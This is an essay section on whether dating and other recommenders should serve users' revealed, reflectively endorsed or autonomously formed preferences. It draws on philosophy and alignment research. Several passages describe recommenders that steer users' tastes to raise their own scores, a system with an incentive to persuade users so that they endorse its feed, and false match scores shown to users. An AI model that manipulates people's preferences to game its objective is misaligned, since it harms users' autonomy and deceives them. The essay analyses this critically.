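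If the twins had swapped apps, both scores would still have been perfect, but each twin would have developed the other's taste. We can't use revealed preference to determine which app would have been better for Ida, because each app would be scored against the taste it had given her. The models by Carroll and colleagues leave the same question open.

The operator could not reliably detect steering by checking users' choices against the weak axiom. If Ida chose a musician over a teacher in January and did the reverse in December, her record would violate the axiom whether the app had steered her or she had learned something about herself. A user whose app steered her from the first day might never have made the January choice, so her record might show no violation.

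One reply is that tastes don't change. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences can explain habits, fashions and the effects of advertising, once we allow for changes in information, prices and income. On this view, Ida's app taught her something about teachers but didn't change her tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that changes in belief can account for every change in preference. This dispute doesn't affect the objection, which holds even if tastes are completely fixed.

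The model by Della Lena and colleagues shows why. In it, a consumer has fixed tastes that she doesn't know, and she draws the statistically correct inference from every experience. She revises her beliefs only when an experience is better or worse than she expected. Suppose Nora overrates how much she enjoys wit by 2 points and underrates how much she enjoys kindness by 2 points. If everyone her app suggests is as witty as they are kind, the two errors cancel out. Her dates go as well as she expected, on average, so she doesn't change her mind. She continues to choose based on mistaken beliefs about her tastes, even though the app's predictions are accurate.

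An operator would have to know Nora's errors to arrange this deliberately. In the model, the most effective way to slow her learning without knowing them is to keep repeating the combinations of traits she has already met most often. A recommender that has settled on a user's "type" could easily do this by accident. However, the consumer in the model takes whatever she is offered, while real users sometimes experiment on their own.

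A supporter of revealed preference might also say that the objection would apply to every choice, since friends, families and films all affect whom people want. That influence is real, and it would be a mistake to demand preferences free of it. But a friend who introduces Ida to teachers isn't usually graded on how many teachers she goes on to like, and doesn't adjust the next introduction to improve the grade. A recommender is graded this way, and it adjusts its suggestions to millions of people to improve its grade.

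The experiments on real platforms give little direct evidence that recommenders change users' tastes. They do show that menus and labels change their choices, which is all the argument's second premise requires.

### Choosing better evidence

An operator could try to keep the standard but be more selective about which choices it counts, for example by inferring preferences only from choices users made before the recommender could influence them. Serving a taste that Ida's app had created would then not count as a success for the app.

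An app that keeps serving its users' initial preferences can't respond to anything they learn later. A man who joins soon after a painful divorce might reject everyone with children, and an app that served his first week's choices would still be hiding parents from him three years later. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. A user's first choices are also limited to the profiles the app shows, and are often made after years on other apps.

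If the app fills some places in the menu at random, users respond to people whom the ranking would have hidden. The operator can then tell whether a user dislikes musicians or has just not been shown any. Random variation also helps users learn their own tastes. Della Lena and colleagues prove that the consumer in their model eventually discovers her true tastes only if her experiences keep varying in every direction, so that no two traits always appear together.

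Learning can still be slow. With experiences of equal size, the total squared error in her estimates can't fall below σ²n²/t, where *n* is the number of traits, *t* is the number of experiences and σ² measures how noisy each experience is. Doubling the number of traits therefore quadruples the number of experiences needed to reach the same total error. Even this rate assumes that she can sample one trait at a time, which is possible with groceries but not with people. An app could get part of the benefit by suggesting people with combinations of traits missing from the user's history, such as someone kind who isn't witty. Some of its suggestions would be worse as a result, for the people suggested as well as for the user.

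A random menu also measures what a user wants now. If Ida's app shows her a random selection in December, she will pick the teachers, because by then she does prefer them. To find out how the app had changed her preferences, the operator would need a comparison group whose menus had been random from the start. Even that group would show only how random menus affect people's preferences, not what people would have wanted without an app.

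The operator could instead count acts that take more effort than a like, such as meeting someone or leaving the app. These are harder to fake and less likely to be impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people choose to use a platform as well as how long they stay, since long sessions among a shrinking number of users are a warning sign. They also suggest offering breaks, which give users who were merely hooked a chance to stop. Users who still want to see more profiles will carry on, so many departures at that point would suggest that the app is moreish.

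Acts that require real effort or sacrifice are rare, however, and often happen where the operator can't see them. Leaving is especially ambiguous on a dating app, because people leave both when they have met someone and when they have given up. Beliefs also influence these acts, since a high match score can keep someone on a boring date. And if an app has changed someone's taste, that person will date, and perhaps marry, according to the new taste. Marriage is excellent evidence that the choice was sincere, but it doesn't show where the preference came from.

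Using all three methods together would be much better than counting likes, because it would correct many errors about beliefs, impulses and missing options. It wouldn't resolve the twins' case, because choosing between two apps that would leave Ida with different tastes requires a judgement about which tastes should count, and more data on her choices can't provide that.

### Whether preferences are the right target

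*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. It criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, including recommenders that treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the most rewarding one. Models of this kind usually allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often, with some random noise. More data averages out this noise but not the recommender's effect on its users, which pushes in the same direction each time.

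Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and revise them as they learn, reflect or adapt to their circumstances. When informed preferences change in a way that isn't simply learning, there may be no fact about whether the old or the new ones are more rational. They therefore propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and agreed on by everyone with a stake in the system. For an assistant, these include respecting a person's values, admitting that some options can't be ranked, and letting values change without manipulating them.

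A comparable standard for a matchmaker would presumably rule out false match scores, no matter how many conversations resulted. It would also give the operator a reason to object to a policy that narrows Ida's tastes to make her easier to please. Revealed preference provides no such reason.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think that matching preferences is adequate for systems with a narrow scope, where people are willing to trade off their values, as when buying groceries or planning a trip. A dating recommender only partly fits this description. Its task is narrow, but it may make recommendations to the same person for years, and someone choosing between a partner who shares their faith and one who makes them laugh may have no settled view of how much of one quality they would give up for the other.

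Much of the later work extends this argument. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the view that preferences are proxies for values, norms and reasons. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, also endorses the criticism of single-target alignment. *Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further and says that standards suited to a system's role may sometimes override preferences.

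That step brings back the worry about paternalism. Traditional matchmakers also had roles and widely accepted standards, many of which kept people within their own caste or religion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that the people being matched must have a say in the standards. This is a good answer, but it only partly solves the problem, because people who have used dating apps for ten years would bring to that discussion views about dating that the apps helped them form.

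## The case for and against serving what users endorse on reflection

The twins Ida and Ruth came to want different kinds of people because their apps had shown them different people, and more data on their choices couldn't settle which taste should count. An obvious next step is to ask them. Under reflective endorsement, an app should serve the preferences a user would approve of after informed thought about those preferences and how they formed. It should get no credit when a user acts on a preference they wouldn't approve of in this way.

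Few people carry out a review like this. An operator must either predict its outcome, which requires software that learns users' second-order preferences, or prompt users to reflect more than they normally do.

### Wishing for a different type

Leila, another invented user, keeps liking people who are charming and unreliable. She has dated four of them, each time with the same result, and she wishes she preferred people who turn up when they say they will. Neither those results nor her wish appears in her likes, so an app that served revealed preference would get steadily better at finding her charming, unreliable people.

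Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in 1971, and Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines the terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as write to a particular stranger. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that leads them to act, and a second-order volition is a wish for a certain desire to be one's will. Leila wants her desire for someone reliable to determine what she does, but on most evenings a different desire does.

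Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wishes he didn't. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on, as MIT's lecture notes explain. Both take the drug, so an observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell them apart. Frankfurt, quoted in Pomona College's notes, says a person exercises free will by "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions". Neither the unwilling addict nor Leila can do this.

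An app that introduced Leila to reliable people would be acting on her own judgement of her desires. The charge of paternalism is therefore weaker here than when an operator substitutes its own idea of a good partner for hers.

Second-order preferences can be worse than the desires they oppose, though. A gay man from a hostile community might wish he were attracted to women, and an app that acted on this wish by hiding men from him would harm him. A supporter of the standard can answer that the wish comes from fear and false beliefs, and that he would give it up after informed reflection on its origin. This is plausible, but then a preference has no special authority just because it is second-order, and the standard depends on what counts as informed reflection.

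### What a fully informed person would want

Full-information accounts of a person's good try to specify what someone would endorse on reflection. According to Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, they hold that what is good for someone is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood, intellectually and imaginatively, their situation and the lives open to them.

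On Richard Brandt's account, a desire is rational if it survives repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton's account depends instead on what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. The difference matters on a dating app because a fully informed Leila would already know how every date would go. She would not need to go on any to find out, but she could still want the actual Leila to go on several.

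These accounts deal well with mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that doctors never reply. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories based on actual, informed and ideal preferences. It argues that informed preference theories are more plausible than their critics allow, but accepts that they face conceptual and practical difficulties.

One difficulty is that information may not determine what a person would want. Connie Rosati, whose paper Norlin reviews, argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. If Leila knew everything, she might be so different that her advice would mean nothing to the actual Leila. Rosati also doubts that one person could appreciate every life as the person living it does, because a devout mother of five and a childless atheist may need different characters to see what is good about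 their own lives. The order of the information could matter too. Someone might find a quiet marriage dull just after imagining a passionate affair, but restful just after imagining a bad divorce.

The philosopher Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, adds that what people want depends on their personalities even when they know all the facts. Suppose a bachelor learns that if he married, he wouldn't want to be married. He may lose interest in marrying. But if he wants to marry because he thinks marriage is sacred, he may still want to, since the value he sees in marriage doesn't depend on whether he will continue to see it.

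We could define ideal preferences as those that track what is really worth wanting. Bykvist objects that these preferences would then be redundant, because the objective value alone would determine what is good for someone. An operator would again have to decide for itself what makes a good partner.

Indeterminacy is a serious problem when users reflecting on their preferences have to compare very different lives. It is less serious for Leila, because almost any sensible way of informing her would lead her to the same answer about whether to date a fifth unreliable man.

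### Recommenders that use considered judgements

Researchers have begun to build recommenders along these lines, mostly for news and social media. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to read it. The researchers trained models to predict both answers.

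In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the articles and then received one recommendation from the other ten. Depending on their group, the article was the one they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. They could accept it or take a random article instead, but everyone read the recommended article whatever they chose. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Apart from the share who accepted, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

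| Outcome | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. An operator choosing by clicks would have chosen the version that users valued less.

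The experiment is large, and the researchers had predicted almost all of these results. But it took people's "ideal" preferences from their answers to a single question, without any informed thought about where those preferences came from. The outcomes may also partly repeat those answers, since someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance will probably say afterwards that it left them better off, whether or not they save any money.

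People often need help to work out what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe the feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. An AI interviewer then questioned a randomly chosen group about the feed's purpose, its topics and the cases they had overlooked. In this group, 48% preferred the feed that resulted from the interview, while 29% preferred the one from their original description. The other participants revised their descriptions alone, with similar instructions, and split almost evenly between their old and new feeds. The questions seem to have helped, but the interviewer also suggested directions and examples, so it may have supplied some of the preferences it appeared to uncover.

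Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested Compass, a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they watch YouTube Shorts. For example, if a user watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create a preference for avoiding video games. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommender. Over ten days, 49.3% of the videos Compass users watched matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% for a group who had to remember to adjust their feeds themselves.

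This is a big difference, but the two groups had only eight and seven people, all from a university. Their preferences were mostly about topics, and they seldom considered whether they were watching compulsively.

The measure of success is a bigger concern for later systems. Barua and colleagues judged each feed by the preferences its user held at the end of the session, and Compass had suggested some of those preferences. A system trained to maximise this score would have an incentive to influence users, because it could raise the score by persuading them to endorse whatever their feeds already contained. Such influence probably doesn't explain the result here, because Compass users added only 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed, and people in the other group created about as many preferences each.

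Reflection can also give people false ideas about themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted help from an AI, but it had almost no relation to their choices. Effort, which they ranked slightly lower, had the strongest relation. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants could adjust their feeds with sliders for different values, and several found it hard to predict what a change would do. Leila may be right that she regrets her type but still misjudge what attracts her to it, so an app that filtered out the traits she blamed might not help her.

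### Whether attraction answers to reasons

A reader can enjoy an article less and still be glad to have read it, but it is doubtful whether anyone should accept a partner they enjoy less because they endorse the choice on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) in which people imagined choosing between two possible partners. One was the better match according to a method they believed to be accurate, and the other gave them a better gut feeling. Participants strongly favoured going with the gut feeling and saw the choice as a matter of authenticity.

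The entry questions whether reason ever requires anyone to love a particular person. If it doesn't, people may have nothing to discover by reflecting on whom they love. Leila could learn every fact about unreliable people and still find them attractive, and no argument would show that her attraction was a mistake.

This limits the standard but does not refute it. Leila already knows that charming people attract her. She wants to know whether to keep acting on the attraction, and four bad relationships are a good reason to stop. An app can respond by showing her different people and letting her find out whether she feels anything for them.

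Many people might decide, after careful thought, that they want an app to follow their gut feelings. The app would then make much the same suggestions to them whether it served the preferences they endorse on reflection or the ones their behaviour reveals.

### Approval before and after the change

Leila can review her conflicting desires together because she has them at the same time, but Ida's taste changed over a year, so her answer may depend on when the app asks.

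The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what they could not have learned without it and also changes them personally, for example by changing their core preferences. Falling in love can do both. People don't know what they would be approving until they have had the experience, and by then they judge it by preferences that the experience has changed.

Some philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul claims, since they can learn from other people's reports and from similar experiences. Coming to prefer teachers is also a much smaller change than becoming a parent, which is Paul's main example. But the encyclopedia notes that love changes people through many small steps, none transformative by itself. A year of suggestions could work the same way, without ever reaching a point where it seemed natural to ask for approval.

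Bykvist gives two cases in which a person's later preferences depend on what they choose. A philosopher can take a teaching post at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose. Someone else is considering marriage and knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and prefer being married if they don't. Ida resembles the philosopher, because she will approve of either app if it asks her only after her preferences have changed.

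Suppose we can put Ida's judgements on a common scale from 0 to 10. Before joining, she would rate the life the teachers' app leads to at 4 and the life the musicians' app leads to at 6. She would later rate her life at 9 if she used the teachers' app and at 8 if she used the musicians' app.

| Whose judgement counts | Teachers' app | Musicians' app |
|---|---|---|
| Ida before the change | 4 | 6 |
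| Both, equally | 6.5 | 7 |
| Ida after the change, about the life she leads | 9 | 8 |

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. Choosing then resembles a group decision, in which each self's values get some weight. With weight *w* on the later Ida, the value of each app is

(1 − w) × earlier judgement + w × later judgement

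The teachers' app comes out ahead only if the weight *w* is greater than two-thirds. The method therefore gives a definite answer only after someone has set *w*.

On OUPblog, Pettigrew considers one way to decide how much weight future selves should get, using the example of a man writing a will he can't later change. The man expects to become right-wing with age, and he wouldn't want to give full weight to a future self whose views he abhors. This suggests giving future selves less weight the further their values are from present ones. The drawback is parochialism, because if a user would outgrow a prejudice, the rule gives little weight to the self who has outgrown it.

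Discounting by distance also offers weak protection against gradual influence. An operator that applied the rule afresh each month would compare Ida only with the person she was about to become, and the two would always be quite similar. The rule could therefore approve twelve small changes that add up to one it would have rejected in January. Measuring distance from her tastes on the day she joined would prevent this, but would tie her more closely to those tastes.

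Paul has two further objections to Pettigrew's approach. It treats a person's future selves like other people, when the decision is about one's own life. It also requires comparing satisfaction between selves, and it isn't obvious that a 9 from one Ida means more satisfaction than an 8 from another.

Bykvist's own solution, in the table's last row, is to give each possible self a say only about the life it leads. If Ida would love a life with a teacher once she was living it, Bykvist sees no reason to rate that life lower because an Ida who never lived it would have disliked it.

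This would be a risky target for a recommender because it resembles real-time reward, the objective under which the app did best by changing Omar's tastes. Bykvist's argument doesn't justify using it as a target, because the argument rests on the assumption that the preferences are suitably rational, autonomous and authentic, and it leaves out the creation of new preferences. But an operator needs to know whether a preference its app produced meets those conditions. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, also argues against a related rule of Bykvist's for well-being at particular times.

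A cautious operator could require users' approval both before and after their preferences change. With a pass mark of 5, this would rule out the teachers' app and allow the musicians' app. But it would also block changes that people resist at first and are later right to welcome, as would serving only their initial preferences.

### Learning to want those who answer

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to argue against the idea that satisfying people's wants is enough for justice. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, but once he no longer wants them, keeping him away from them seems to do him no harm. A preference like his, formed because the alternatives seemed out of reach, is called an adaptive preference.

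Candidates of kind A turn Omar down nine times out of ten, and he could adapt in several ways. He might stop approaching them because he expects a no, in which case only his belief about his chances has changed. He might tell himself that As are shallow, just as the fox in the usual telling falsely believes the grapes are sour. Or he might come to prefer Bs, even with the facts and his chances held fixed. Only this change of taste is an adaptive preference in the strict sense.

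Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. On this view, the person's own appraisal distinguishes these preferences from sour grapes. A man of 70 who used to want a partner of 30 may have started to prefer women his own age after years without replies. If he understands how his preference changed and is glad of it, it would be odd to tell him that his contentment is a mistake. Bruckner admits that the test needs more work, since people can endorse irrational preferences even after reflection, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

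How much Omar's approval of his new taste should count depends largely on whether the As really were out of reach, which the operator partly controls. A reciprocal recommender may have shown his profile to few of the As who would have liked him, because those women seldom logged in. If so, and he approves of his new taste while believing that hardly any A would have him, his approval depends on an error that the app helped to cause. To make an informed judgment, he would need to know how many As had seen his profile and how many had said yes.

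Preferences shaped by prejudice are a harder case, even when people know how those preferences formed. Suppose members of one racial group get few replies from people outside it because of prejudice, and some of them come to want only partners from their own group. If they know exactly why and still approve, Bruckner's test seems to allow an app to serve their preference, which is probably right. But an operator that cited their contentment as a reason not to tackle the prejudice would be making the mistake Elster described.

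### When the app produces the approval

The hardest objection to reflective endorsement is that the recommender can shape users' reflection as well as their preferences. People may adjust their ideals to match the partner they have, as Devenport and colleagues note, and would then approve of whichever partner they ended up with. If so, Ida's approval shows very little about whether her app served her, because she would have approved of the other app's results too. An app could also raise its approval rate by making its users easier to satisfy.

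The same problem affects a defence of nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that nudges can make people better off "as judged by themselves". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew replies that the later self's judgement isn't enough when the nudge helps to change that self, and proposes judging the nudge by the person's past, present and future values, each given a weight.

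One response is to tell Ida how the app influenced her and ask whether she approves of the process. This would expose influence that works only when users are unaware of it. Many OkCupid users would presumably have rejected the false match scores if they had known about them at the time.

But Ida can know everything the app did and still be grateful, because she judges the process by its result. A couple who met through a clerical error may be glad of it without thinking that matchmakers should make more errors. The operator could instead ask Ida whether she would have approved if the same process had given her a taste for musicians. That is a better question, although she would still answer it as someone who now prefers teachers. The operator also writes the disclosure, and users in an experiment by Kleinerman and colleagues rated explanations as more transparent when they didn't describe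 how the system worked.

Asking beforehand keeps the app from influencing the answer, at least for someone new to dating apps. But Ida would have to judge a taste she has never had, and in the 43-country project's follow-up survey, the ideals that single people had stated months earlier predicted almost nothing about whom they wanted later.

She could instead agree to something more general. Paul suggests that people can rationally choose a transformative experience because they want to discover who they will become, and Ida might well tell an app to surprise her. But the encyclopedia points out that this doesn't help with a choice between two transformations, so it wouldn't help Ida choose between the two apps, since both would surprise her.

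Agnes Callard's account of aspiration works better when the user has a direction in mind. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can have a reason to start tasting it before they understand what there is to appreciate. Similarly, Leila can ask for help learning to value reliable people, although she doesn't yet see their appeal. She chose the change in advance and can later say whether it was worth it. Ida never chose to become someone who prefers teachers, so the app can't defend its influence on her in this way.

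The operator could also compare Ida with people whom the app didn't steer. Suppose 90% of users who mostly saw teachers approve of having a taste for teachers, compared with 30% of users who saw a random selection. If the groups were large and users were assigned to them at random, the gap would show that exposure affects approval, but not which group was right. The first group may have discovered how much they enjoy teachers' company, or the app may have changed both their taste and their opinion of it.

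Bykvist would go further and deny that the second group's attitudes matter here, because how people would have felt about a life had they not led it is irrelevant to how good it is for them when they do. That seems right as a claim about Ida's happiness. But it also means that we can't tell from her happiness whether the app was entitled to change her. Some philosophers therefore add conditions on a preference's history that apply whatever the person later thinks of it.

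## The case for and against making autonomy the standard

Ida is glad that she prefers teachers, but that doesn't settle whether her app was entitled to give her that taste. Under the autonomy standard, the answer depends on how the preference formed and what alternatives she still had, so an app can fail even when the user likes the result. An app can also pass when an honest introduction leads a user, Leila, to fall for someone who makes her miserable. She may regret the attraction, but nobody has interfered with her autonomy.

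The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates basic autonomy, which most adults have, from ideal autonomy, which few people or none may reach. It is reasonable to ask an operator not to damage basic autonomy, but hardly anyone's tastes would meet the ideal standard, with or without an app.

### How the preference formed

In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed a test for whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire, which Mele (1993) quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Under this test, the person is autonomous if they paid attention to how the desire was developing and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

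Christman's test depends on how Ida would have reacted while her taste was changing, not on how she judges the change afterwards. Suppose she had known all year that her app kept showing her teachers because teachers tended to answer. Her new taste passes if she wouldn't have minded, but fails if she would have switched apps in March, however happy it makes her in December. This improves on reflective endorsement, but by June her tastes would already have partly changed, and that would affect her reaction.

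The test also requires someone to guess how a person would have reacted. Christman's later theory depends on whether reflecting on a trait would alienate a person from it, so that they felt constrained by it and wanted to repudiate it. A review of his book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people who have never thought about how they live could pass, and that others could then decide on their behalf whether they were autonomous. A dating company would be a particularly poor judge because it would be ruling on its own conduct. It could get some evidence by telling a random sample of users what the app was doing to their suggestions, while it was doing it, and counting how many objected.

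### Three definitions of manipulation

Autonomy also requires that an influence not bypass or exploit a person's judgement, and philosophers disagree about which influences do.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally targets a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Deception is one form of manipulation. On this view, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice, whereas a nutrition label isn't, because it helps people think about their choice.

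For Robert Noggle, manipulation is more like trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that on Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Nagging and peer pressure needn't involve any such fault, so in 2025 Noggle widened the account to define manipulation as inducing a mistake, which includes giving in against one's better judgement.

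Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude instead. On this definition, someone manipulates a person if they aim to make that person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk originally called this careless influence. The later name is the indifference view because, as Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "careless" suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

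### What options remain

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A ban on manipulation therefore wouldn't protect people's options, and Raz also requires that they have an adequate range of them. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. In Wall's version, the man fell in by bad luck, and nobody tricked or forced him. He still can't lead his life on his own terms, because none of the choices he has in the pit matter much.

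Another of Wall's cases is closer to a dating app. Someone believes they have several options and, after thinking them over, picks the best, which happens to be the only one they really had. They got what they would have chosen anyway, but when they learn the truth, they judge that their choice lacked something significant. For Wall, autonomy depends partly on what people could have done if they had decided differently.

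Whether a person has an adequate range of options depends not only on their number but also on their variety and on whether the person sees any of them as worth pursuing. For Omar, a thousand Bs may be a less adequate range than ten people of both kinds. Adding an option can even reduce autonomy. Wall calls an option "enticing" if people tend to take it up once they have it, and some enticing options lead people to do what they had resolved not to do. A fifth charming, unreliable man would be such an option for Leila.

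The economist Robert Sugden thinks institutions should widen people's opportunities and leave their preferences alone. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he objects that economists who correct people's choices assume an "inner rational agent", whose consistent preferences would appear if the person stopped making errors. Psychology gives no account of such an agent, and people's sense of what matters may vary with context as much as their choices do. Opportunity avoids this problem because people can value it without knowing their future preferences. A 30-year-old, for example, has good reason to want a larger pension without knowing whether, at 80, they will spend it on a cruise, on care or on stray dogs.

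Sugden's argument lets us compare the twins' apps without deciding which of Ida's tastes should count. Before she joins, Ida doesn't know whom she will want in a year, so she has reason to choose an app where she can find both teachers and musicians over one that offers only teachers. But if one app offers only teachers and the other only musicians, neither obviously gives her more opportunity, and the argument gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

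Sugden's proposal also needs adapting to a service that people use because they can't look at everyone. Someone who sees six profiles a day gains nothing from thousands of other profiles without a way to search them. *Taking psychology seriously*, a paper in the Journal of Economic Methodology, calls the proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of psychology. The students who were less satisfied after choosing from 24 daters than from 6 illustrate the difficulty, although Sugden could reply that satisfaction was never the criterion.

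### Four practices

The table applies these ideas to four things a dating app might do. The second, third and fourth columns use the definitions by Susser and colleagues, Noggle and Klenk, in that order.

| Practice | Hidden influence? | Induces a fault or mistake? | Indifferent to the user's reasons? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a false match score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
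| Repeating a face without saying so | Yes, if deliberate | Unclear | Yes, if the only aim is more likes | Slightly |
| Truthfully saying that someone likes the user | No, unless the timing exploits a weakness | No, unless it prompts a choice the user thinks unwise | Depends on the operator | No |
| Silently narrowing the menu by ranking | Depends on intent | Yes, if meant to make the menu look complete | Depends on the operator | Yes |

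A false match score undermines autonomy under every definition. OkCupid showed users a number it knew was wrong, which gave them no genuine reason to write to a match. The score probably fails Christman's test too, since most people would have resisted if they had known.

Susser and colleagues hold that even beneficial manipulation does harm, because it damages the process of deciding. On this view, a false 90% match score would do harm even if it led to a happy marriage. They compare such manipulation to a lifelong bad habit vanishing overnight. The person would be pleased, but might also be confused and suspicious about what had happened. Susser and colleagues allow that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh this harm. That exception doesn't apply to OkCupid, because it could have tested its score by hiding it.

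Definitions of manipulation give different results when a platform repeatedly shows a user the same face. Users can see the face each time, but they probably don't know that repetition is making them like it. Susser and colleagues' definition applies if the operator repeats profiles to produce that effect, but not if the ranking just keeps putting the same person first, because then nobody intended it. On Noggle's account, the fault is hard to identify because liking someone who looks familiar involves no false belief, though perhaps the user is giving one candidate too much attention. For Klenk, the answer depends on the operator's attitude. Repeating a profile because people often miss something important the first time is different from repeating it because repetition produces likes.

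**A truthful notice** is the easiest practice to defend because it gives the user a relevant fact. It could still be manipulative on Klenk's definition, for example if a company tested true and false notices and kept the true ones only because they produced more messages. It seems odd to call this company manipulative but not an honest company whose users receive exactly the same notices, but the definition concerns how the influencer acts, not what happens to the person influenced. There is also good reason to distrust the first company's next notice.

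The timing of a true notice can also make it exploitative. An operator might hold the notice back until a lonely user is about to delete the app. Susser and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a psychiatrist's advertisement reaches people suspected of having depression at the times of day when they feel worst. That placement exploits them even if everything in the advertisement is true.

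**A silently narrowed menu** needn't impair anyone's judgement. Omar may choose sensibly among the Bs he sees, but he thinks he is choosing among everyone suitable, which is the problem in Wall's second case. Seeing only six profiles out of thousands doesn't by itself make his range of options inadequate, since every app has to leave most people out. The range becomes inadequate when the ranking removes a whole kind of person he would want to approach and he has no other way to find them.

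### Influence that people notice or nobody intends

The definitions differ sharply on whether people can be manipulated by influence they know about. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online advertising who doesn't plan to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how they work and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk counts this as manipulation. Susser and colleagues don't think manipulation has succeeded once the target knows about it, because that knowledge becomes an ordinary part of the target's deliberation.

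Suppose Leila has resolved not to write to another charming man, and at midnight her app openly recommends one as "your type". She knows what the app is doing and writes to him anyway. The hidden-influence definition of manipulation doesn't cover this. Noggle's newer account does if the app works by getting her to act against her better judgement, and Klenk's does if the operator cares only about getting her to write. The broader definitions seem right here, because knowing what the app was doing didn't help Leila keep her resolution.

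But Klenk's definition is very broad. It covers parents who steer small children without explaining why, and Klenk accepts this because manipulation, on this view, isn't wrong by definition. An operator would then need a separate theory of which manipulation to avoid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, Anne Barnhill suggests instead identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. For a company deciding whether to repeat profiles, this is probably more useful than an agreed definition.

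An autonomy standard covers gradual, unplanned drift in users' preferences that a ban on manipulation could miss. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, so it may not apply to the simulated recommender built by Carroll and colleagues, which nobody told to change its users. Klenk leaves open whether a recommender could itself be a manipulator. Christman's test and Raz's condition for autonomy apply either way, because neither requires a manipulator.

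*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so it takes empirical research to show that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. That research couldn't rely on asking people whether they feel in control, because made-up advice increased people's feeling of control in the experiment by Tong and colleagues.

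### Why single out platforms?

If Ida had come to like teachers because of a favourite aunt, nobody would say that this undermined her autonomy.

But none of these theories requires that a taste have no causes. Christman's later theory even allows for commitments so deep that a person couldn't give them up. Susser and colleagues say that people can usually reflect on the influences around them and take them into account. They think digital platforms make this harder because they hold detailed records of each person's weaknesses, adapt to that person continuously, and become less noticeable as people get used to them.

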